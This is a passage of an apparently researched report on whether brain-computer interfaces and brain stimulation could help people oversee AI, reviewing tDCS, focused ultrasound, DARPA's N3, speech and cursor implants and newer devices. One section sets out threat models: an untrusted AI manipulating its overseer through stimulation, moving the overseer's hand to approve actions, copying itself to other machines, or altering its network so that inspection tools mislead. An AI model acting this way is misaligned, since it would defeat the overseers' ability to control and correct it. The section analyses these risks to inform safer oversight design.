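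A choice among four distinguishable smells carries at most 2 bits. If each smell took one four-second breath to recognise, the rate would be 0.5 bits per second, but some came on over several breaths. The nose has about 400 types of receptor, and language models represent the meaning of a paragraph as a list of hundreds of numbers, so the engineers speculate that smell could carry much more information and that a person could learn to smell what a paragraph means. If that worked, an AI could convey its internal state to an overseer without translating it into words.

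This would require controlling hundreds of signals independently. The ultrasound had a wavelength of 5 millimetres, and the whole bulb is only 6 to 14 millimetres long, so each burst probably affects many kinds of input at once. The engineers did perceive different smells when the beam targeted spots about 3.5 millimetres apart. But producing four smells doesn't show that the beam can control four independent signals, let alone 400, and nobody has shown that a person could learn such a code.

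### Whether stimulation improves attention and learning

Stimulation that only changes a person's mental state doesn't need a high bit rate. An overseer might wear electrodes to stay alert through a dull shift or to learn faster what a suspicious action looks like.

Some sham-controlled trials, in which a comparison group wears the equipment but gets little or no current, have had promising results. In 2014 Lindsey McIntire and colleagues kept 30 military volunteers awake for 30 hours. Ten received tDCS, ten received caffeine gum, and ten received sham stimulation and ordinary gum. The tDCS group stayed more vigilant than either of the others. In 2012 Vincent Clark and colleagues trained people to spot concealed threats in pictures of realistic scenes, a task similar to looking for faults. An hour after training, people who had received a current of 2 milliamps had improved about twice as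 much as those who had received 0.1 milliamps.

Reviews that pool many studies are less encouraging. In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues reported that a single session of tDCS had no significant effect on healthy people's cognitive performance in any of 59 comparisons. Critics objected to how they selected and combined studies. In 2016, Josefien Dedoncker and colleagues pooled studies of tDCS over the front of the brain and found that healthy people responded faster by about 0.1 standard deviations, without a reliable gain in accuracy. An effect of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile for speed to the 54th.

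Even small pooled effects can be overestimates if researchers publish mainly positive results. In 2017 Jared Medina and Samuel Cason examined the p-values in published tDCS studies of cognition. Among the significant results, they didn't find the many very low p-values that a real effect should produce. The evidence for alternating current is somewhat better. Shrey Grover and colleagues pooled 102 studies in 2023 and found modest to moderate improvements in cognition, but the studies stimulated different brain regions at different frequencies, so the result doesn't identify a setting that would help an overseer.

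Mind-wandering is one of the main problems in long periods of monitoring. A 2015 experiment suggested that tDCS could make people's minds wander more, which would be useful evidence that stimulation can influence attention at all. Nya Boayue and colleagues repeated the experiment with 192 people in several laboratories, committing to their analysis in advance, and found evidence against the effect.

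Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) may help some tired people on some tasks, but the evidence is too weak for a company to rely on it. Any trial with overseers should compare it with coffee and shorter shifts, which are cheaper.

### Focused ultrasound in 2025 and 2026

Focused ultrasound is the most promising way to send signals into the brain from outside, because it can reach small, deep targets. *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* (Neumann and Darmani, 2026) calls it the closest non-invasive equivalent to deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes.

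The most precise system for healthy people comes from University College London and Oxford. *Ultrasound system for precise neuromodulation of human deep brain circuits* (Martin, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a helmet with 256 ultrasound sources that together produce a focus 1.3 millimetres wide and 3.4 millimetres long. The focus has a volume of about 3 cubic millimetres, roughly a thousandth of the focal volume of a conventional small ultrasound device. It still contains tens of thousands of neurons, so the helmet can influence a small structure but can't write a detailed pattern into it.

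The researchers aimed the ultrasound at the lateral geniculate nucleus, a structure of about 80 cubic millimetres that relays signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. Seven people watched a flashing checkerboard while the helmet delivered a 0.3-second pulse every three seconds. The visual cortex on the stimulated side became more active than it did without ultrasound, and the other side didn't change. In three of the seven, the researchers also aimed at a nearby structure and saw no such effect.

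In a second experiment with four people, 80 seconds of rapid short pulses reduced activity in the same part of the visual cortex for at least 40 minutes. The effect was no longer significant in a scan that began about 140 minutes after stimulation. An effect that lasts this long would interfere with a stream of separate messages but would be useful for changing a person's state. The experiment measured brain activity and doesn't show that anyone saw better or worse.

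The helmet is also impractical for an overseer to wear at a desk. It works inside an MRI scanner, with water between the head and the ultrasound sources. Each person needs a custom-made mask, as well as a CT scan of their skull so that software can correct for how bone distorts the sound. Even with the mask, the target shifted by an average of 1.5 millimetres between sessions, more than the width of the focus, so the system had to correct its aim each time.

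Sara Pecchia reports that Bin He's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University combined ultrasound with a BCI that reads brain signals and tested the combination on 25 people. Participants spelled words by attending to moving patterns on a screen, and they made fewer mistakes when ultrasound stimulated a brain area that processes motion. The ultrasound improved their brain signals by strengthening attention but did not convey which letter to choose. If the benefit extends beyond spelling, this may be a more realistic model for oversight than a device that writes messages into the brain.

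Audible sound is a serious problem in ultrasound experiments. Ultrasound is too high-pitched to hear, but switching it on and off hundreds of times a second can produce an audible buzz. Two studies in 2018 found that much of the brain activity ultrasound seemed to cause in rodents came from the animals hearing it. In 2024, Benjamin Kop and colleagues reported that sound could also explain why ultrasound appeared to suppress the motor system in people, an effect earlier experiments had attributed to direct stimulation.

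The comparison with a nearby target makes it less likely that sound explains the helmet's results, since a pulse to either place should sound much the same. But in the first experiment, the comparison covered only three people. The smell experiment switched its ultrasound on and off 1,200 times a second, a rate well within the range of hearing. The researchers played loud music to mask the sound, and they also argue that the ultrasound sounded alike at the different focal spots.

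The usual safety measure is the mechanical index, which indicates the risk that pressure changes will form damaging bubbles in tissue:

mechanical index = peak negative pressure (in megapascals) ÷ √(frequency in megahertz)

If the helmet's target pressure of 0.775 megapascals is the negative peak, the mechanical index is 0.775 ÷ √0.555, or about 1.0. An international group of ultrasound researchers has proposed a limit of 1.9, along with a limit on heating. A device within these limits is unlikely to injure someone in a short session, but the limits are much weaker evidence that an overseer could safely use one every working day for years.

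### DARPA's N3 programme

In 2018, DARPA began the most ambitious attempt to build a brain-computer interface for healthy people, the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme, or N3. It sought a portable device that could both read signals from able-bodied soldiers' brains and send signals into them. DARPA's reasoning closely resembled the argument for using BCIs to oversee AI. Al Emondi, who ran the programme, expected AI, unmanned vehicles and cyber operations to make some conflicts too fast for people to manage with existing technology, and hoped that a better interface would keep commanders meaningfully involved.

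The targets were specific. A device had to interact with at least 16 separate places in the brain, each about one cubic millimetre, and complete a round trip of reading and writing within 50 milliseconds. If each place could receive an independent yes or no 20 times a second, the rate would be

16 × 20 = 320 bits/s

This is many times faster than reading, but it is only what the interface can carry, and an overseer probably could not consciously take in most of it.

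In 2019 DARPA funded six teams, which tried combinations of light, ultrasound, magnetic fields and electricity. Some worked entirely from outside the head. Others took what DARPA called a "minutely invasive" approach, in which a person would first receive tiny particles or new genes that made neurons easier to detect or control. Those approaches don't count as non-invasive here, even though they need no surgery.

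In one of the clearest published results, a team led by Rice University used magnetic fields in 2022 to make genetically modified fruit flies spread their wings within about half a second. The experiment showed that selected neurons can be controlled remotely, but half a second is ten times N3's limit for a full round trip. No team appears to have publicly shown a device that meets the read and write targets in a person. N3 probably advanced the individual methods, but it has not produced an interface that would let a commander keep up with an AI.

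### Whether an AI could manipulate its overseer

A device that did meet those targets would create a new danger, because an untrusted AI might use it to manipulate the overseer. niplav argues that if an AI confined to a computer by its developers could write to a person's nervous system, it might take control of the person and use them to start copies of itself on other machines. Limiting the connection to a few bits and one small region might not prevent this, niplav argues, because the brain's regions are connected to each other. People have also had a long time to develop defences against manipulative speech, but no time to develop them against hostile signals sent directly to neurons.

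Shulman likewise opposes giving an untrusted AI access to people's brains. In *We have to Upgrade*, he sees more promise in using BCIs to establish trust between people, for example by letting American and Chinese leaders verify that the other side is telling the truth about an AI treaty.

One reply is that present devices carry too little information to persuade anyone of anything. A 300-word argument contains about 1,500 bits, at 5 characters a word and 1 bit a character. At BrainNet's maximum rate, sending it would take

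1,500 bits ÷ 0.125 bits/s = 12,000 s = 3 hours 20 minutes

An overseer could read the same argument on a screen in 75 seconds, and text can be persuasive. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that a short written conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect remained two months later. The AI in that study was correcting false beliefs, but a similar ability could help an AI talk an overseer into a bad decision.

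niplav acknowledges that an AI could manipulate people without writing to their brains. If it knew which tools an overseer used to inspect its network, it might alter the network so that the tools displayed something misleading, such as signs that it was suffering from confinement. Banning stimulation would leave this risk and the risk from persuasive text untouched.

The number of bits a device sends is a poor measure of its danger when the device can move the body or shift a person's state. In the cannon experiment, one bit made a receiver who was listening to an audiobook press a touchpad without knowing what the press would do. If the button under an overseer's hand approved an agent's action, an AI that controlled the coil could approve the action by moving the overseer's hand.

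Stimulation can also affect decisions. In 2006 Daria Knoch and colleagues applied 15 minutes of magnetic pulses to the front of the brain, then offered people unequal shares of a sum of money. If they refused an offer, neither side got anything. After stimulation on the right side, people accepted the least fair offers about 45% of the time, compared with 9% after sham stimulation. They still judged those offers to be unfair. An overseer in a similar state might recognise that an AI's action was unacceptable and approve it anyway. The groups were small, and accepting money is very different from approving an AI's action, but the experiment makes this worry less hypothetical.

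If someone is manipulated by text, a colleague can check the words later. A log of brain stimulation would record where and when the pulses were delivered, but nobody could reliably work out from it how they had affected a particular decision. The overseer might not notice either, if the altered judgement felt like their own. *Multi-Person Brain-To-Brain Interfaces* (Hildt, 2019) discusses autonomy and informed consent in connection with BrainNet, where everyone involved was human and had agreed to take part. Both are harder to protect when the sender is an AI whose aims nobody fully knows.

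BrainNet offers some evidence that people can learn to distrust a bad signal. The software falsified one Sender's answers in 10 of the 16 trials, and the Receivers' decisions came to follow the other Sender more closely. But the Receivers learned after every trial whether the block had fitted. An overseer rarely gets such quick and clear feedback, and feedback would help less if the stimulation changed how the overseer interpreted it.

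Greater precision would increase both the benefits and the risks. The helmet can already change activity in one small visual structure, and similar equipment could target circuits involved in fear or reward. A device that could make a dangerous action feel alarming might also make it feel harmless. Portability would matter as much as precision, because an attacker today would have to persuade the overseer to lie in a scanner wearing a water-filled helmet.

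Designers could reduce the risk by preventing the AI from controlling the stimulation settings. Separate hardware could fix the location, strength and timing of each pulse, and let the AI trigger only one or two sensations that the overseer had learned beforehand. This should block most attempts to alter the overseer's mood or judgement. But the device could then do little more than a watch that vibrates when something needs attention.

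## Trials of implants and of less invasive devices

The best brain implants let paralysed people talk through a computer at 50 to 75 words a minute. That is about as fast as the average person types, or a little faster, but less than half the speed of normal speech. Electrodes inside the brain can record individual neurons, so these trials show what a BCI can do when it doesn't have to record through the skull. Other companies hope to get much of the benefit with less surgery by putting electrodes in a blood vessel or on the brain's surface, or by imaging blood flow with ultrasound.

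### Speech implants

A speech implant records from the part of the brain that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. When the user tries to say a sentence, a neural network estimates which speech sounds they are attempting, and a language model turns the sounds into words. Each row of the table gives the main results for one person, and the two rows for Davis describe the same man.

| Speech implant | Words a minute | Words wrong | Vocabulary |
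|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 125,000 |
| University of California, San Francisco, 2023 | 78 | 25% | 1,024 |
| University of California, Davis, 2024 | About 32 | 2.5% | 125,000 |
| University of California, Davis, 2026 (silent speech) | 50 | 3.5% | 125,000 |
| Neuralink, 2026 (company's figures) | 75 | 5.8% | 125,000 |

The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* gives the error rates for 2023 and 2024. The Stanford implant had an error rate of 9.1% with a vocabulary of only 50 words.

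The man in Davis has provided by far the best evidence about daily use. He is in his forties and has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used 256 implanted electrodes at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, without researchers present. He kept a full-time job and communicated almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute. His alternatives, a mouse he moved with his head and people who had learned to understand his speech, each gave him fewer than 7 words a minute.

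When the participant copied sentences from a screen and made sounds as he tried to speak, the decoder got over 99% of words right at 31 words a minute. Mouthing the words silently tired him less and was faster but less accurate, with 96.5% of words right at 50 words a minute. In everyday use, he rated 53% of his sentences as completely correct and fixed another 13% himself. He called a further 26% "mostly correct", but one of these was "very decision because you will see so many jokes", which an overseer could not safely send to an AI agent.

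Neuralink's faster result is harder to assess. According to *«Телепатия»* (2026), the company announced in October that a participant had reached 75 words a minute in the first week. It described this as comparable to conversation, but Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports that the company's own target for conversational speed is 140. Error rates also matter more for an instruction than for a chat. If errors fall independently, the chance that a 12-word instruction contains none is

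(1 − 0.058)¹² ≈ 49%

At 0.8%, the lowest error rate that Card and colleagues report, it would be 91%. Errors tend to cluster, so the real chances are probably somewhat higher.

According to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026), Musk predicted on 30 October that output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". These implants decode attempts to speak, so the user still has to form each word in turn. Better decoders could bring them closer to ordinary speech, but to go far beyond it, an implant would have to decode something else, and the trials provide no evidence of a much faster stream of messages to decode.

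Paradromics implanted its device in its first long-term user in June 2026. By September she could choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren by phone. The company reports two sentences that came out exactly as she intended but gives no speed or error rate for the session, so it isn't clear how the device compares with other implants.

### Inner speech and AI agents

In August 2025 Erin Kunz, Frank Willett and colleagues reported that they could decode sentences that people only imagined saying. They worked with four people who already had implants. In real time, the decoder got 14–33% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words and 26–54% wrong with 125,000. Imagining speech could be less tiring than attempting to speak, but decoding it is much less accurate.

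The experiment also tested whether an implant might pick up thoughts that the user didn't mean to send. When participants silently counted shapes on a screen, the researchers found traces of the numbers in the recordings. An implant could therefore send an order that an overseer had considered and rejected. As safeguards, the researchers trained a decoder for attempted speech to ignore inner speech, and made an inner-speech decoder wait until the user imagined an unlocking phrase, which it recognised more than 98% of the time.

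Neuralink has built a prototype in which a participant uses an implant to give spoken-style commands to Grok, xAI's AI agent, which then carries out tasks on a computer (Chip.pl, *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować*, 2026). The engineers also replaced the physical button that started and stopped decoding with software that detects when the user wants to speak. This helps users who are losing the ability to press a button, but it removes a simple way to confirm that a command was deliberate.

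Neuralink's prototype shows that an implant user can direct an agent, but not that they can supervise one. The company tested it with one participant and has published no figures for its speed or reliability. The agent presumably receives the same kind of text it would get from a keyboard, so the participant can't see what it is doing any better than a keyboard user could.

### Cursor control

Implants come closest to matching healthy people at moving a cursor. Researchers usually have the user select highlighted squares in a grid, and calculate

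bit rate = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ time

where N is the number of squares. On a grid of 14 by 14, a correct selection counts for log₂ 195, or about 7.6 bits. The man in Davis averaged 2.90 bits per second, which works out at one correct selection every 2.6 seconds if he makes no mistakes.

Neuralink's participants are much faster. According to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026), one of them reached 11.32 bits per second in 2026, up from the company's previous record of 10.39. Neuralink says that able-bodied people average 8 to 10 with a mouse, as Tesla Mag reports. If so, this participant was faster than the average mouse user, at least for short periods. But this compares one person's record with an average, and the company made both measurements. Mouse users in the Brainfingers study reached only 4.8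 to 6.4 bits per second on a different task, so comparisons between laboratories are unreliable.

The record is also close to the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister predicted for Neuralink's electrodes, though better decoders might raise it.

An overseer rarely needs to select very small targets, because designers can make the buttons for allowing, pausing or stopping an agent large. When Card and colleagues used a grid of 36 larger squares, the same man scored 1.67 bits per second with his implant and 2.59 with an eye tracker, which needs no surgery. The implant was better only on the finer grid, where eye tracking fell to 0.80.

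Paradromics advertises a far higher rate on its benchmark page, over 200 bits per second, which is 10 to 20 times the rates it reports for Neuralink and the academic BrainGate trials. The company ran this test before it had a long-term human user. It played sequences of tones to sheep and measured how well the tones could be identified from the brain activity the implant recorded. This is a fair test of how much the hardware can record, which Jiang calls interface capacity. Because the sheep made no decisions, it doesn't measure how fast a person can make them.

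### Electrodes in a blood vessel

Synchron's Stentrode can be implanted without opening the skull. A doctor inserts a mesh tube carrying electrodes into the jugular vein and guides it through the blood vessels to a large vein beside the motor cortex, which controls movement. The tube expands against the wall of the vein and stays there. In the first version, 16 electrodes send signals through a cable to a unit in the chest.

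Ten people have used that version. The first four had the procedure in Melbourne, according to the University of Melbourne's *Synchron's update*, and six more took part in an American trial called COMMAND. Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study* reports that, within a year, none of the six had a serious adverse event in the brain or blood vessels that was linked to the device. They could point and click, and users have sent messages, shopped online and controlled a smart home.

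A vein wall and a layer of membrane separate the electrodes from the brain, so the signal is weaker and more blurred than one recorded inside brain tissue. The device mainly detects a few intended movements, which a computer can treat as clicks or simple choices. Ratios published by Paradromics imply a rate of about 1 bit per second, but Paradromics competes with Synchron and has an interest in making the difference between their devices look large. That rate might be adequate for an overseer choosing among a few commands, but an EEG cap used with flickering targets can do the same job faster and without an implant.

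The second version, which replaces the external wire with Bluetooth and has fewer electrodes, had trouble in its first patients. *Имплант для управления компьютером силой мысли не прошёл первые испытания* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Synchron paused recruitment for its trial in the United States, Canada and Australia because of a fault in the cable between the implant and the electronics. The company says the fault doesn't endanger patients and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not order the pause. Synchron must complete a larger "pivotal" trial before asking the FDA for permission to sell the device. It also plans a separate device that would reach outside the blood vessels, which suggests that it wants more signal than it can record from inside a vein.

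### A film on the brain's surface

Precision Neuroscience makes a device that is less invasive than electrodes inserted into the brain but still requires surgery. The device, called Layer 7, is a thin, flexible film with 1,024 electrodes spaced 0.4 millimetres apart. A surgeon can slide it through a narrow slit in the skull and lay it on the brain without piercing the tissue. Each electrode records the combined activity of the neurons beneath it.

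This gives enough detail to distinguish the brain areas for individual fingers, according to an atlas of recordings from 70 patients that Precision Neuroscience (2026) announced in October 2026. The company also decoded arm movements in real time and classified spoken words and eight facial expressions. But the atlas contains about 180 hours of recordings, an average of about two and a half hours per patient. The man in Davis has used his implant for more than 20 times as long as all 70 patients' recordings combined.

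The recordings are short partly because the FDA cleared the film in 2025 for no more than 30 days in the body, as Precision Neuroscience notes. Doctors have used it in more than 110 procedures at 18 institutions. Many of the recordings come from people who were already having brain surgery for another reason. They show that surgeons can place the film and get a good signal, but provide little evidence about wearing it for years. In July the company was still preparing its first long-term study.

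Other surface electrodes have lasted much longer. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a woman with late-stage ALS who used one at home for about seven years without a major technical failure. In another study in the review, a man controlled computer applications with six spoken commands for three months, and the decoder never needed recalibration. A likely reason, according to *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS*, is that a surface electrode averages over many neurons and so is less affected by the loss of any one of them.

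Six dependable commands might suit an overseer better than 125,000 unreliable words. They would still have to compete with six keys.

### Functional ultrasound imaging

Functional ultrasound could show activity across a much larger part of the brain than an implant can. A probe sends thousands of sound pulses a second into the head and records their echoes. Software filters out the echoes from still tissue, leaving those from moving red blood cells. A rise in blood volume suggests that nearby neurons have been active. The ultrasound start-up Aleph argues in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, which is enough to move a cursor but not to read thoughts spread over many regions.

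The best results have come from animals and people with an opening in the skull. In 2021 Sumner Norman, Mikhail Shapiro and colleagues imaged the brains of two monkeys preparing to move their eyes or a hand, and a decoder predicted which they would move and in which direction. In 2023 members of the same group decoded up to eight directions in real time. A year later, Claire Rabut and colleagues imaged a man whose surgeons had replaced part of his skull with plastic after an injury. Through a thinner window in the plastic, they could tell when he was playing a connect-the-dots game or strumming a guitar.

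With the skull intact, the sound has to cross the bone twice, on the way in and on the way out. The bone's uneven thickness also bends the waves, so echoes from one point appear to come from several. Plastic interferes with the signal much less, but a healthy overseer would need surgery to have a plastic window put in the skull.

Aleph reported in June 2026 that it had made a three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain through the intact skull. This is a promising step for imaging, but the image shows where the vessels are, not which neurons are active. The method also needs microbubbles, tiny gas bubbles that doctors inject into the blood to strengthen the ultrasound echoes. Bridge Neurotech, another start-up, has raised $13.5 million to read the brain by ultrasound without surgery, according to Constantin's *'The pieces are finally in place'* (2026).

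Even a perfect skull-penetrating probe would have the same delay of several seconds as other methods that follow blood flow. The monkeys had to hold their plan in mind for a few seconds before moving, which gave the signal time to develop. An overseer who wanted to stop an agent could do it faster by pressing a button.

### Merge Labs

Merge Labs is the best-funded attempt to build a high-bandwidth interface without putting electrodes in the brain. It launched in January 2026 with $252 million from investors including OpenAI, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* says the size of OpenAI's share is unknown. The co-founders include Altman, as well as Norman and Shapiro, who worked on the ultrasound experiments on monkeys.

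Merge says it will connect with neurons using "molecules instead of electrodes" and exchange information with them by ultrasound. The molecules could solve the problem of delay. Ordinary functional ultrasound infers neural activity from blood, but a molecule whose echo changed when a neuron fired would show the activity more directly. Shapiro's laboratory at Caltech has worked for years on one candidate, the gas vesicle, a hollow, gas-filled protein shell that some microbes use to float. It reflects sound well, and researchers have engineered versions whose echo changes with the level of calcium, which rises inside active neurons.

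Such molecules would have to get into the brain. One approach is to inject them, but the brain's blood vessels keep out most large particles, and the molecules would eventually break down. Another is to deliver genes, probably inside a harmless virus, that make neurons produce the molecules. Merge hasn't publicly committed to either approach.

Calling this "non-invasive" would be a big stretch. A person might need no surgery, yet their neurons could carry foreign genes for life, even after they stopped wearing the ultrasound headset. Their immune system might also react to the virus or the new protein. DARPA's term for similar ideas, "minutely invasive", is more accurate. Merge promises only to avoid implants in brain tissue, which is a narrower claim than being non-invasive.

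No published human data show that Merge's approach works. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* says the company is already testing on patients with head injuries, but gives no results. This may be a confused reference to Forest Neurotech, the non-profit from which Merge reportedly emerged. Forest had planned a British trial of an ultrasound device in patients missing part of the skull. Such a trial could test the imaging, but not the molecules. Merge says it thinks "in decades rather than years", so it is unlikely to help anyone oversee AI systems in the next few years.

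### From patients to healthy overseers

Paralysed people and healthy overseers face the same surgical risks for very different benefits. The implant in Davis let its user communicate about eight times as fast as his best alternative did. An overseer who can dictate at 160 words a minute would communicate at about a third of that speed with the implant. A patient may reasonably accept a risk of infection or bleeding to talk to his family again, but that does not settle whether a company should ask an employee to accept the same risk for a device that is slower than dictation.

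The size of the risk is also uncertain. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviews implants inside the brain, on its surface and in its veins, and concludes that no type should yet count as generally safe. The groups are small and sometimes overlap, and long-term follow-up is incomplete. Neuralink says that none of its first 21 participants had a serious adverse event caused by the device. But if the true risk were p, the chance of seeing no such event in 21 people would be

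(1 − p)²¹

If each person's risk of a serious event were about 13%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none, so the result can't confidently rule out a risk of one in eight. For the six people in Synchron's trial, the corresponding risk is 39%. Ruling out a risk above 1% would take about 300 people without a serious event.

Implant durability has improved, but it varies. About 85% of the electrode threads in Neuralink's first patient came loose, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*, and the company restored his cursor control by changing the software. In the Davis trial, more than 90% of the electrodes in each array still detected neurons after 19 months. That result is encouraging for a patient, but 19 months is short compared with a career. Replacing an implant also requires another operation, whereas an employer can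 replace a headset every two years or take it back when someone resigns.

None of the trials tested whether the devices could resist an attacker. Security matters more for oversight than for a patient at home, who mostly needs the system to work, because someone who oversees a powerful AI would be an obvious target. An attacker who altered the decoder's output could forge an approval without touching the overseer's brain, and a language model's fluent output would make the forgery look natural. Recordings could also leak. The Australian Human Rights Commission found that 24 of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies could sell their users' data, according to *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026), although the commission did not examine Neuralink.

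Implants also have very few users. Neuralink had implanted just over 30 people by November 2026, when the FDA allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). China has approved an implant from Neuracle Technology for sale, but it is meant to restore hand movement after spinal injuries, according to Fierce Biotech's *Epia Neuro launches with BCI device to help stroke patients* (2026). UNIAN reports that Neuralink plans to start implanting healthy people by 2030. The first useful trial for oversight would then have to compare healthy implant users with equally trained colleagues who use a keyboard, and count how many of an AI's faults each group catches.
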